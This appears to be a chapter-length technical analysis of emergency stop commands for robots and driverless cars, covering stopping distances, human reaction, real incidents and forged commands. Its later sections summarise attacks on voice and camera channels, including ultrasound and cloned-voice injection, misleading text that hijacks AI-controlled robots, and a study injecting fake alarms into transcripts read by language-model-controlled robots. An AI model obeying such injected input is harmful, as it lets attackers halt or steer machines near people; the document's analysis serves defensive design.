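The smart ring's median delay from cue to standstill was 2.18 seconds for speech and 1.24 seconds for gestures. In that time, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel up to 55 centimetres with speech and 31 centimetres with gestures. The transport robot at Chalmers, at its top speed of 1.2 metres a second, would travel up to 2.6 metres with speech and 1.5 metres with gestures. The actual distances would be slightly shorter because a machine slows down while it brakes.

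Speed matters more than this suggests, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose an arm starts to brake one second after the first sign of danger, then slows by 125 centimetres per second every second. From 25 centimetres per second, it travels 25 centimetres before braking and 2.5 centimetres while braking. From 50 centimetres per second, it travels 50 centimetres before braking and 10 centimetres while braking.

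A fast machine covers a significant distance during even a brief confirmation step. Lin and colleagues' drone acts only when two successive checks agree, which takes about 0.2 seconds. A drone flying at 5 metres a second travels a metre in that time.

Machine standards use similar reasoning to decide how far a safeguard must be from a danger. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, has long used this formula for the minimum distance S:

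S = K × T + C

For a light curtain, K is the speed at which a person approaches, usually 1.6 metres a second for someone walking. T is the time from when the person breaks a beam until the machine is at rest. C is an allowance for how far a hand could reach through the curtain before a beam detects it. If the machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres plus C from the moving parts. For a robot that moves around among people, engineers also add the distance the robot travels before it stops.

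A spoken stop does not fit this formula. The light curtain detects a person automatically, and engineers can measure the longest time the machine then takes to stop. With a spoken stop, T also includes the time a person takes to notice the danger and say the word, and that time has no upper limit. If the person does not notice the danger, or the detector misses the word, the machine does not stop. No distance is large enough to allow for that, which is another reason a spoken stop can only add to other safeguards.

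Designers can still reverse the calculation to find a speed at which a spoken stop would usually be in time. If a user notices a problem when the cup is 10 centimetres from their face, the arm would have to move at less than about 4.6 centimetres a second, given the smart ring's median delay for speech. A faster keyword spotter might reduce the delay to about 1.1 seconds, which would allow about 9 centimetres a second. Half of all stops take longer than the median, so the safe speed is lower than these figures.

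A stop that comes too late is as bad as a miss. The smart ring's speech channel stopped the robot in 94% of attempts, but a quarter of those stops took longer than 2.61 seconds. If a robot would hit someone 2.61 seconds after the first sign of danger, only about 70% of spoken stops would prevent the collision. The miss probability m in the cost formula should therefore be the probability that the machine does not stop in time, which is about 30% here, not 6%.

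## Whether people can use the command in an emergency

A detector with a low miss rate helps only people who manage to give the command. They have to notice the danger, recall the word or gesture, and produce it while frightened. Afterwards they need to know whether it worked, so they can repeat the command or get out of the way.

Users' failures to notice an emergency or say the stop command could easily outnumber the detector's misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users of an assistive arm each face an emergency. Eighty notice it in time, and 70 of those 80 manage to say the command. A detector that misses 6% of commands halts the arm for about 66 users, and one that misses 1% halts it for about 69. If the arm moved slowly enough for 90 users to notice in time, and the same share of them spoke, the detector that misses 6% would halt it for about 74.

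### Noticing the danger

The near miss at the dance workshop in *Somatic Safety* developed slowly. The robot arm was replaying a recording from a second arm by mistake. Seventeen seconds before the operator pressed her red button, she and a colleague at the controls had turned to follow the arm. Nine seconds before the press, the dancer glanced at the operator, and the colleague stood up. Nobody stopped the robot sooner, although everyone was watching it. A person watching television while an arm brings them a drink would probably notice a problem later than they did.

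A sudden danger leaves less time to respond and can briefly take away control of the body. Startled people involuntarily blink, hunch their shoulders and bend their arms. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) treats these movements as a hazard because they can bring a person into contact with the robot. The researchers tested 29 participants to learn how a robot's motion affects the chance of an involuntary movement, then built a program that limits the robot's speed to keep that chance below a set level. This limit should also help people use a spoken stop command, because they are more likely to be able to speak if they haven't just been startled.

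Some people freeze in an emergency and briefly do not move or speak. They can't give a voice or gesture command during that time, so they depend on protection that needs no action from them, such as a light curtain or a low speed limit.

### Recalling the command

Someone who notices danger needs a command that comes to mind at once. For *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions Between Pedestrians and AVs*, Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to imagine meeting a driverless car at a crossing. The respondents rated and ranked five spoken commands, such as "Car, stop" and "Car, go ahead", and nine gestures shown in short videos.

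Most respondents (67.7%) ranked "Car, stop" first. Only 10.5% ranked "Car, slow down" first, although its average rating was about the same. Among the gestures, the conventional single raised palm was ranked first by 42.7% and in the top three by 80.6%. Respondents rated it slightly higher than two raised palms, which the researchers had labelled "emergency stop". When asked which gesture should accompany "Car, stop", 86.3% chose the single palm and 8% chose two palms.

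These results are a good reason to build a detector around the everyday word and sign. They are weaker evidence that people would recall them in an emergency, because the respondents chose from a list. A pedestrian facing a car that isn't slowing down may shout "hey" or "no", or just scream. They are also unlikely to begin with "Car", which the researchers' prototype requires before it treats speech as a command.

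The survey can't show how people behave under threat. Respondents filled it in online, with no moving car, traffic noise or time pressure, so they could compare the options and pick the one that looked clearest. The survey also didn't offer jumping back as an option, though for a pedestrian in real danger that is usually better than speaking to the car.

The sample was also narrow. About three quarters of the respondents were aged 20 to 24, three quarters were men, and all but seven answered in Portuguese. The six respondents aged 35 to 44 gave the gestures a median score of 2.2 out of 7, compared with 5.2 among those aged 18 to 24. Six people are too few to show that age affects the scores, but the possibility matters because many pedestrians are over 35.

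Clérigo and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend an outdoor experiment with a real vehicle. To find out what people do in an emergency, researchers would have to surprise them safely, for instance with a vehicle that doesn't seem to brake but is kept behind a barrier. They would then record each person's first reaction, including silence.

### Preferring voice to a button

*Voice Command Recognition for Explicit Intent Elicitation in Collaborative Object Transportation Tasks* (Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with a real robot at a robotics institute in Barcelona. Each of 23 volunteers carried an aluminium bar through a maze with a humanoid robot. At each junction, the volunteer told the robot which way to go, by pressing buttons on the bar's handle in one round and by saying "go", "left" or "right" in another.

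The buttons had no noticeable delay and made no recognition errors. The voice system was slower and sometimes wrong, which the researchers attribute to a Bluetooth microphone and the noise of the robot's wheels. Even so, 20 of the 23 volunteers thought voice was the better system for the task.

So people will put up with an imperfect detector when a mistake leads to a wrong turn. Participants could also correct the robot by pushing or pulling on the bar. But nobody in this study had to stop the robot by voice, and someone who likes steering by voice might still want a button if the robot is about to run over their foot.

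### Getting the word out

The people at the dance workshop showed their alarm for about ten seconds through glances, movements and one concerned noise, but nobody spoke, so even a perfect speech detector would have detected nothing. It can feel rude to be the first to shout in a quiet room with an audience, so it might help to tell people in advance that they may shout "stop" and have them do it once.

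Those who do speak in an emergency will often sound different from the recordings that trained the detector.

| Condition | What happens to the sound | Likely effect on a detector for "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Shouting | The pitch rises, and the vowel grows longer and louder while the consonants gain less | It receives a loud "o" with a weak beginning and end, and the microphone may distort |
| Fear | The voice may shake, turn breathy or break off | A stammered "st-stop" may resemble none of the training recordings |
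| Noise | Quiet consonants disappear first, and people raise their voices | The effects of noise and shouting combine |
| Mask | High-pitched sounds lose the most strength, including the hiss of "s" | "Stop" becomes more like "top" |
| Accent | Sounds shift towards the speaker's first language, so a Spanish speaker may say "estop" | It does worse if the training recordings lack that accent |
| Child's voice | The pitch is higher, and young children often leave out the "s" | If its makers trained it to reject "top", it may reject the child |
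| Speech impairment | Speech may be slow, slurred or quiet, and may get worse with tiredness | It may work in the morning and fail in the evening |

A mask or a child's voice can make "stop" sound like "top", which is a reason not to train every detector to reject "top". In a home with small children, the maker should probably accept the extra false alarms.

Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu tested their seven detectors on the accents of ten volunteers from their institute, none of whom spoke English as a first language. Five were Spanish, and the others came from China, France, Iran, Italy and Mexico. All ten read lists of commands aloud in a quiet room. The detectors identified 93% to 96% of the words, compared with 95% to 98% on standard recordings. For the two detectors with a vocabulary of eight words, the error rate more than doubled, from about 2% to between 4% and 5%. These figures are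 averages over all the words, so the detectors could do better or worse on "stop".

Clérigo and colleagues tested how street noise affected their prototype, in which the pedestrian wears an augmented-reality headset with a microphone. A large speech model on a nearby server detected the word "car" in 96.8% of commands without noise and 93.5% with it. The detection rate of a smaller model on a portable computer fell from 93.5% to 87.1%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/31, so the test probably used 31 commands, and the noise caused one extra miss on the server and two on the portable computer. That is too few commands to measure the effect precisely. The voice was also synthetic, with no accent, hesitation or fear.

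The smaller model took 0.37 seconds to recognise what the speaker wanted, compared with 0.44 seconds for the server. A car moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels about 3 metres in 0.37 seconds, before it has begun to brake. Clérigo and colleagues rightly conclude that neither speech nor gestures can serve as an emergency control for a car, which has to detect pedestrians and brake by itself.

Their prototype also ignores any command it recognises with less than 80% confidence, on the principle that doing nothing is safer than acting on a misunderstanding. That makes sense for "go ahead" but not for "stop", because ignoring it means the car keeps moving.

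The researchers suggest that users record their preferred commands several times so that the system can adapt to them. For someone with a speech impairment, this could help more than any general improvement in speech recognition. The command could be any sound that the person can make reliably and rarely makes by accident, even if it isn't a word. The recordings should include times when the person is tired or ill, because the command must also work when they are least able to push the arm away.

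Makers can't frighten test participants badly, but they can test in conditions closer to an emergency than reading a list in a quiet room. They could ask people to shout from another room, speak through a mask, or give the command while out of breath from climbing stairs. They could then report the miss rate for each condition.

### Making the sign

Noise and accent don't interfere with a gesture, but the user needs a free limb and some control over its movement. Someone carrying a tray has to drop it or signal with an elbow. Three of Clérigo and colleagues' respondents asked for gestures that were simpler, quicker or possible with one hand. Eight said that gestures with a similar starting position or movement could be hard to remember.

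Being restrained is a more serious problem than having a hand full, because a robot that has pinned one arm may also block the other from view. A wheelchair user with little arm movement may be unable to raise a palm even outside an emergency. Other users have a tremor that makes it hard to hold a pose, or lack some of the fingers that a hand detector looks for. The maker should let the system learn a movement these users can make reliably, such as turning the head, and should test it in their normal sitting position.

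A thick glove hides the finger joints and tends to hold the fingers together, so an open palm can look like a single flat shape. Training images should therefore include the gloves people wear at the workplace. In darkness, an infrared camera with its own light source can still detect the hand, but the person may not see the robot coming and so won't make the gesture.

Many people raise both hands in front of them without having to remember to when something comes at their face, and this looks a lot like the two raised palms in the survey. A robot that halted for this posture would protect people who had never learned a command. It would also halt when somebody stretched or caught a ball, so perhaps it should slow down first. The dancer in the workshop drew both arms in instead, so the robot would need to recognize more than one protective posture.

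It can also be unclear whom a correct sign is meant for. Four respondents in the survey paired the raised palm with "Car, go ahead". The researchers think these respondents pictured themselves holding back the car so that another pedestrian could go. At a junction with several cars and people, a palm meant for one car may stop another. This is a nuisance but seldom dangerous, and a robot should not wait to work out whom a stop gesture is for.

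### Knowing that it worked

The operator at the dance workshop pressed her button correctly, but recalled thinking, "my God, I haven't pressed it properly." The arm had frozen with a loud clunk, so she knew almost at once that the button had worked. *Somatic Safety* suggests that operators practise beforehand to learn how the button feels.

Unlike pressing a button, speaking a command gives no physical feedback. For a second or so, the user sees the robot arm still moving and doesn't know whether the detector missed the command or the arm is about to brake. A tone when the detector recognises the command would help them decide whether to shout again. The tone should be short enough not to mask a second shout, and a light should accompany it for users who are deaf or in a noisy room.

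Clérigo and colleagues recommend that the system signal four separate stages to the user: it has received the input, has recognised the request, has accepted or rejected it, and is responding. This is sensible for a pedestrian interacting with a car. For an emergency stop, two signals are probably enough, one for "recognised" and one for "stopped and staying stopped". The second should come only once the machine has stopped moving, because someone who trusts an early signal may reach into the path of an arm that is still braking.

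The "staying there" signal matters most when the machine was already still. If a car is stopped at a junction when an officer raises a hand, the officer can't tell from its behaviour whether it has recognised the order or is just waiting for a gap in traffic.

### A person with a button

At the dance workshops, each of the two robot arms had its own operator, who kept a hand near an emergency button. This avoids most of the problems of speech and gesture commands, because the operator is watching, has no command to remember, and needs to make only a small movement that no detector has to interpret.

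It still took about two seconds from the arm's sudden change of direction to the press. This figure is rough because the transcript's times are rounded to whole seconds, and most of the delay was probably spent judging the danger rather than moving the hand. The time to reach a button matters much more when nobody is standing next to it. At 1.6 metres a second, the usual walking speed in machine standards, someone 3 metres from the button needs almost 2 seconds to reach it. Stopping the smart-ring robot by saying "stop" would take about as long, including braking and the delay in its rather slow speech channel. Speech therefore starts to have an advantage when the button is a few steps away, or even closer with a fast keyword spotter.

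A dedicated operator may also hesitate. In another session, the arm touched the back of a dancer moving beneath it. The operator grimaced and tensed her shoulders, with her hand over the button, but did not press it. She explained afterwards that she thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose, and that she had wondered whether shutting the robot down was her decision. She may well have been right not to press the button, since the dancer described the session as one of her nicest moments with the robot, but an operator who has to guess what someone else wants will sometimes be wrong.

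The dancer knows whether the risk is intended, and a spoken stop would let her act on that knowledge. But the operator can see a danger behind her back. Giving both of them a way to stop the robot is better than choosing between them. It also avoids having to decide whether the person with the button should be an expert in robotics or in dance, which the group debated afterwards.

The main drawback of a dedicated operator is cost. One person per robot is affordable for a workshop or a trial, but not for an arm that someone uses at home all day. The person with the button at home is usually a carer who is also doing other tasks, such as cooking.

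### People who never learned the command

Some people who encounter robots in public have never learned how to operate them. On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were dealing with a suspected weapons incident when Dot, a DoorDash food delivery robot, drove up. According to Geo News (2026), the robot did not turn back when warned. The officers were raiding a house, and KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) reports that they used flash-bang explosives on a window. Nobody on the scene could operate the robot, so the police contacted DoorDash, which sent a technician to take it away in a truck.

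The company replied that "Dot stopped and waited safely while authorities managed the scene." La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí!* reports that the company also told a newspaper it was still investigating. Like the company, the article says the robot stood still, in its account while officers ordered it to turn around.

The reply and the complaint can both be true, because the police wanted the robot to leave and it stood still. Stopping is a reasonable default when a robot can't determine what to do, but the front of a house during an armed raid is a bad place to stop. The reports don't establish whether Dot registered the orders or stopped only because its sensors detected that the way was blocked. A better stop command would not have helped the officers, because the robot had already stopped. They needed a way to move it, which could be as simple as a handle and wheels that roll freely.

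Driverless cars are supposed to understand the signals that officers already use. Waymo (2024), which runs the largest American robotaxi service, said its cars respond to first responders' hand signals in real time. TÜV SÜD, a testing company, confirmed on a closed course that the cars could recognise officers' instructions.

Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on Waymo's filing with the American road safety regulator, describes a collision on 8 May 2026. An officer directing traffic gave a Waymo car a hand signal to stop. The car recognised the signal and stopped before the line, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo linked no other collision to this fault.

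The car recognised the signal correctly, so its failure does not contradict the closed-course test. It no longer obeyed the signal once a passing truck blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there. Anyone testing a stop gesture should therefore hide the person after the machine has stopped, and check that the machine stays stopped.

Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The recall was a software update, which Waymo completed on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

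Police had described similar behaviour earlier. In *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), published by the American police research organisation PERF, a deputy chief in San Francisco says that the cars have "tremendous trouble" with human traffic control. She recalls a Waymo that stopped for a motorcycle officer and then drove around him into a lane reserved for a motorcade. The car had no external voice channel, so an officer could not talk to it from outside. The police officials interviewed did not think that driverless cars endangered the public more than human drivers do. However, the cars did not always respond correctly to standard signals, even from experienced officers.

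When signals fail, the other ways to stop a Waymo take longer or need contact with the car. PERF reports that an officer can disable self-driving by opening a door. Officers can also call a hotline, which asks for their name and agency and the car's identification number, licence plate and location. Neither method works on a car driving past. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, officers were holding back traffic with their patrol cars on a Californian freeway in November 2026 when a Waymo tried to get around them, and one officer had to steer into its path to block it.

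Training helps only some of these people. Waymo has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, up from 15,000 in 2024. But a lieutenant in Austin told PERF that staff shortages make it hard for officers to attend, and the San Francisco deputy chief doubts that her officers would remember 50 procedures from 50 companies. Pedestrians get no training. Makers should therefore agree on a few signals that work on every vehicle, starting with the raised palm that most people already know.

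A carer who comes to a disabled person's home for a single shift is in much the same position as those officers. During the handover between carers, the new carer should therefore practise stopping the arm once by voice and once by button. This takes less than a minute and shows the carer what the arm does when it stops and whether it recognises their voice.

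## Forged commands and who should be allowed to stop a system

A forged command is a stop or restart command that an attacker causes a system to accept as genuine. Forged commands often work even though nothing in the system has failed. If a prankster shouts "stop" at a delivery robot and the robot halts, the microphone, detector and brakes have worked as intended, and a more accurate detector would make the prank work more often. Designers can change whose commands the system accepts and how much harm a forged command can do.

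Polish trains apply the emergency brake when they receive a radio signal called "radio-stop". In *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, Schneier quotes a researcher who explains that the system neither encrypts the signal nor checks who sent it. Like a shouted "stop", the signal works no matter who gives it.

### What a forger might want

Some forgers only want to cause a nuisance. In August 2023, police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, on suspicion of sending the radio-stop signal three times on a Sunday morning. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports a leading cybersecurity website's view that the incidents were most likely a prank. According to TVN24's *Po sygnałach radio-stop pociągi nagle stawały. Sąd łagodzi kary*, prosecutors counted 18 trains that stopped or were at risk of stopping, and the trial court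 found no serious material damage. On appeal, one man still received a year in prison and the other a fine of 16,000 złoty.

Forged stop commands go from a nuisance to a denial of service when somebody keeps sending them. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions two days after the arrests. Such an attack succeeds if it makes the service unreliable or leads staff to ignore the signal, even if no single halt does any harm.

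An attacker could also choose a moment when stopping is dangerous. In April 2025 ABW (2025), Poland's internal security agency, announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who, it said, had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for over a year, at the risk of a major disaster. But the head of the company that runs the tracks says in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that forged signals stop trains without endangering them, because the controller and the driver check with each other at once and the train moves on within minutes. Neither is a neutral judge, since the agency was announcing its own success and the company wants to reassure passengers. Both may be right about different places, because a train is probably safer standing in open country than on a bridge.

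*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who feeds false readings to a legged robot's distance sensor, triggering an emergency stop on a staircase. The robot falls and damages itself within half a second.

A false release is usually the most dangerous forgery because it starts a machine next to someone who believes it is safe, whereas the other forgeries are meant to stop the machine. For example, someone might have stopped a robot arm and be pulling their sleeve out of its gripper when a loudspeaker in the room plays the release word. A forged radio signal cannot restart a stopped Polish train in this way, because the driver moves off only after talking to the controller.

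### How attackers forge commands

The easiest way to forge a stop command is to say it or play it from a loudspeaker left nearby. A broadcast could play it in many homes at once. Schönherr, Dubois and their colleagues found that television already sets off smart speakers by accident, and a programme that played a command on purpose would probably set them off more often.

Spoken commands can also let an attacker take control of a robot, not just stop it. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* describes a controlled test in which the research group DARKNAVY took over a commercially available humanoid robot by talking to it. The hijacked robot then spread the attack by short-range radio to a second robot that was not connected to the network. An attacker with that much control doesn't need to forge a stop command, which is another reason to keep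 the local stop path separate from the software that handles conversation.

Recordings and cloned voices matter when the system does check who is speaking. Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues tested home speakers from Apple, Amazon and Google in *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants*. All three devices checked for the owner's voice only on the wake word, so anybody could give the order that followed. All three accepted a recording of the owner, although Apple's rejected recordings at first. Amazon's device also accepted imitations from all four voice-cloning programs tested, Google's from three and Apple's from one. The tests were done in a quiet living room with the sound source within a metre of the device, so the results might not apply to a factory or a street.

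Some attacks use signals that people cannot hear. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers showed that ultrasound or a laser beam aimed at a microphone can produce the same electrical signal as a spoken command. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the range of the best-known ultrasound attack as 1.75 metres. The laser reached 110 metres, but it needed costly equipment and a clear line of sight. The attack introduced in *SUAD* sends ultrasound through a tabletop, so objects on the table hardly affect it. It activated the voice assistants on six phones in about 90% of attempts.

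Newer work examines AI models that take spoken input. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes inaudible speech that can deliver commands to such models on ordinary devices. *MetaGuardian* (2025) describes how attackers hide commands in songs or conversation. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid robot security, lists inaudible commands, hidden audio and visual deception among the threats to the robots' speech and gesture channels.

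An attacker gains little by using inaudible signals to forge a stop command, because shouting also works. The main advantage is that nobody can tell why the robot keeps stopping. Inaudible signals are much more dangerous when a spoken command can release the stop, because a person whose sleeve is caught in the gripper would get no warning that the robot was about to move.

Attackers can also exploit cameras. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes attacks that place misleading text in view of a robot's camera. Its scenarios included drones making an emergency landing. These attacks work on AI models that read text and may follow it as an instruction. They would not affect a gesture detector that only measures the distance from wrist to ear. But anyone in view can forge a gesture by making it, and a life-sized poster of a person with a raised palm might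 fool a camera that cannot measure depth.

| Forgery | What the attacker needs | Range | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own voice or gesture | To be near the system | Earshot or line of sight | Takeover of a humanoid robot by speech, in a controlled test |
| Recording of the owner | A clear recording and a loudspeaker | Within 1 metre in the test | Three of three home speakers accepted it |
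| Broadcast | A programme playing near the device | Any room where it is on | Accidental activation of smart speakers |
| Cloned voice | A sample of the owner's speech and a loudspeaker | Within 1 metre in the test | Each of three home speakers accepted at least one |
| Ultrasound through a table | A transmitter on the same table | 1.13 to 1.58 metres, depending on the material, for success half the time | Phones activated and carried out commands |
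| Laser | Costly equipment and a clear line of sight | Up to 110 metres | Voice assistants accepted commands |
| Text in view | A place to put the text | The camera's view | Hijacking of AI-controlled robots |

### An attack on the stop command itself

In most of these studies, researchers forged wake words or ordinary requests such as "play music". Only Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, appear to have attacked a stop command so far. They studied robots in which a language model receives a transcript of everything the microphone picks up and chooses the next action.

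The researchers simulated a household robot and tested four models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and OpenGVLab. At each step, the model received a picture of a room, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript into which the researchers had inserted a short alarm. They used 15 alarms, including "stop", "emergency stop" and warnings of smoke or a spill. The model then chose from 25 actions, including stopping.

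When the instructions told the models to trust the audio, the five most effective alarms halted the robot in 67.6% of trials on average. Playing different alarms in succession was more effective than repeating one. Google's model stopped the robot in 80% of trials after three identical alarms and in 98.3% after three different ones. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different alarms as independent evidence of an emergency. Treating signals this way is reasonable when several sensors agree, but a single loudspeaker could produce all of these alarms.

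They then tried to stop the attack by changing the models' instructions. Telling the models to obey only registered voices lowered the average only slightly, from 67.6% to 57.8%, and two of the four models halted more often than before. The models received only text, so they could not tell who was speaking. Telling them to treat all audio as unreliable cut the average to 11.7%, but they then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards.

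Even when the robot did not halt, the attack could still disrupt its task. When instructed to distrust audio, Alibaba's model halted in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the alarm instead of proceeding with the task. It often did this without an attack as well. After subtracting those cases, the attack increased disruption of all kinds by about 31 percentage points.

These results also show that a language model performs badly as a stop detector. The inserted text was the same text that a frightened person's shout would produce, so each alarm the models ignored would have been a miss if the danger had been real. When instructed to trust audio, the models ignored the five most effective alarms about a third of the time. Across all the instructions, the single word "stop" halted the robot in only 10.4% of trials.

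The experiment involved no microphone, loudspeaker or moving robot, so it does not measure how often an attacker in a real room would succeed. It also did not test a separate keyword spotter. A spotter designed to accept "stop" from anyone would halt for nearly every clear forgery. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking who is speaking before the text reaches the model, and using hardware interlocks or a separate safety classifier. Verifying voices makes sense for ordinary orders, but for stop commands it could block people the robot ought to obey.

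### Why anyone should be able to stop a machine

The argument for accepting a stop command from anyone has three premises: refusing a genuine command can kill someone, an unwanted halt usually does little harm, and checking identity causes missed commands and delays. If all three are true, a system should obey a stranger's "stop" even when it is probably a prank.

The costs used earlier to compare detection thresholds show how probable the prank can be. Let p be the chance that a stranger's command is genuine, M the cost of ignoring a genuine command and F the cost of an unnecessary halt. Refusing costs pM on average and obeying costs (1 − p)F, so the system should obey when:

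p > F / (F + M)

In an invented example, an unnecessary halt does 1 unit of harm (F) and ignoring a genuine stop command does 10,000 (M). The system should then obey if at least one command in 10,000 is genuine. If F is 1,000 instead, about one command in 11 has to be genuine. The argument for obeying therefore depends mainly on how little harm an unnecessary halt does.

A voice check rejects every unregistered person by design, even when their stop command is genuine. Suppose that 30% of genuine stop commands come from unregistered visitors and new carers, and that the check wrongly rejects 5% of commands from registered users. The system would then refuse 33.5% of genuine commands (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05), in addition to those the detector missed. A more accurate voice check could remove at most 3.5 of those percentage points.

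A driverless car is a difficult case because a sudden halt on a motorway can cause a collision, so it should not brake hard there in response to a shout from the roadside or a passing vehicle. The case for letting anyone stop the car is much stronger in a car park. Someone who sees a child behind a reversing car should be able to stop it, and a prankster gains little, since anyone can already stop a cautious driverless car by standing in front of it. The car should always obey a passenger's "stop", but on a motorway it should do so by pulling over as soon as it safely can. It only needs to establish that the voice came from inside, for example by comparing the sound at several microphones, and does not need to recognise whose voice it is.

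Stopping a surgical robot can also be harmful if it leaves an instrument in a bad position inside the patient. But very few people can enter an operating theatre, and any of them may be the one who notices a problem. Restricted entry already provides most of the protection that an identity check would. A voice check would make the robot miss some genuine stop commands, because surgical masks muffle speech and a stand-in nurse may not have registered their voice. The robot should therefore accept a stop from anyone in the room, and designers should focus on making the halted position safe. They should also keep outside audio, such as a video call with a colleague, from reaching the stop detector.

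Anyone should be able to stop a security robot's movement, but the command should also alert a guard and leave the robot's cameras, alarm and connection to the guard working. If "stop" disabled the whole robot, a burglar could shut it down by saying the word. But the robot could also injure a burglar, or an employee misidentified as one. Stopping only the movement would not satisfy an owner who wants the robot to chase or block people, but a robot that uses force on people needs a stop that those people can use.

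A public robot that pranksters halt all day is different, because the small harms add up. Suppose that a delivery robot suffers 60 prank halts a day, each causing 1 unit of harm, and that a missed emergency causes 10,000 units. The prank halts then do about as much harm in 167 days as one missed emergency. If genuine emergencies are rarer than one every 167 days, letting anyone stop the robot does more harm than it prevents, and the owner has a motive to switch the feature off. The best remedy is to make each halt less disruptive. The robot could call a remote operator who checks the cameras and releases it within seconds. It could also avoid school gates when pupils are leaving.

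### Checks on the speaker

Speaker verification turns a voice into a list of numbers that describes features such as pitch and tone. The system compares this list with one stored when the user registered, and accepts the speaker if the two are similar enough. Requiring greater similarity keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users, especially when illness or fear has changed their voices.

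Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested a strict voice checker that wrongly accepted only one in 10,000 attempts by other people speaking normally. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The checker accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the imitations from three cloning programs. An attacker may need less speech. *VoxMorph* (2026) blended two people's voices from 5 seconds of audio and got past a strict checker in 67.8% of attempts.

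Speaker verification therefore rejects honest strangers, who are often best placed to see a danger, and accepts many attackers who have prepared. It does work against a casual prankster with no recording of the owner. These rates also come from ordinary speech. A shouted "stop" lasts less than half a second and may sound quite unlike the registered voice, so the system would probably reject genuine users more often.

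A liveness check tries to determine whether a sound came from a living person rather than a loudspeaker or speech synthesiser. Hong and colleagues also tested a synthetic speech detector and measured its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech.

| Test of the synthetic-speech detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
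| Cloning programs it had trained on | 0.83% |
| The same programs, with background noise | 16.24% |
| The same programs and noise, after training with noise | 2.55% |
| Eight speech synthesisers it had not trained on | 24.84% |

At the last of these rates, a robot that required a liveness check would refuse about one genuine stop command in four. The exact figure is uncertain because the test used only 326 recordings, but attackers can choose new synthesisers that the maker cannot train the check on in advance. People do no better; in listening tests by Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling synthetic voices from real ones. A carer who is asked by phone to release the arm should therefore not rely on recognising the caller's voice.

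Liveness checks also discriminate against some disabled people. A person who cannot speak may use a communication aid that turns typed or selected words into synthetic speech. A robot that rejected all synthetic speech would ignore that person's "stop".

Defences against inaudible signals do not have this problem, because no human voice produces ultrasound. Liu and colleagues built a defence for phones that emits its own inaudible signal to interfere with ultrasonic commands. It blocked over 98% of them in tests at half a metre, and the phones still responded to normal speech. A filter in front of the microphone's amplifier can also help, though *MetaGuardian* notes that modifying commercial microphones is difficult in practice. A maker should use such a defence on a spoken stop only after tests show that it does not increase misses when people shout.

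A secret stop phrase prevents strangers from stopping the robot, even when they have a good reason to. Once someone uses the phrase in an emergency, everyone within earshot knows it, and any phone that was recording has a copy. Makers should therefore print the stop phrase on the robot.

Rate limits meant to deter pranks can make a robot harder to stop. If the owner configures it to ignore "stop" for ten minutes after five false halts, an attacker could trigger five halts and leave the robot unstoppable by voice. A limit could also block real commands, because people would repeat "stop" if the robot were malfunctioning. Steinberg and Gal tested a related rule, telling the models to act only on three or more signals within five seconds. It reduced forged halts to 9.1% on average, the lowest of any instruction they tried. But a person in danger would have to shout three times, and an arm moving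 at 25 centimetres a second covers 1.25 metres in five seconds.

It is safer for a robot to obey every "stop" and change what it does after repeated false halts. After five, for example, it could alert an attendant, travel more slowly or return to its base.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

A system should accept a stop command on weak evidence but require strong evidence to restart. Under this rule, anyone can halt the machine by voice, gesture or button. To release it, an authorised person has to check that the danger is over and then operate a physical control, such as a key switch on a panel from which they can see the machine.

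The formula for strangers explains the difference. With a restart, the costs change places. Refusing a genuine release costs F, because the machine stands idle a little longer, while accepting a false one can cost M, because someone may still be in the way. The system should therefore accept a release only when:

p > M / (F + M)

With the same invented values, a stop is worth obeying if it has at least a one in 10,000 chance of being genuine and safe to act on, but a release is worth obeying only if that chance is at least 99.99%. No voice check in these studies comes close to 99.99% against a prepared attacker. The calculation overstates the risk by assuming that every false release injures someone, but even if only one in 100 did, the threshold for a release would still be about 99%.

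A spoken release word breaks the rule because it makes restarting as easy as stopping. The clearest example is the arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, which moves again when someone says "OKAY". The paper describes no check on who says the word, so a visitor, a television or an attacker's loudspeaker could release the arm. An attacker could also wait for the user to say "stop" and then play "okay", cancelling the genuine command almost at once.

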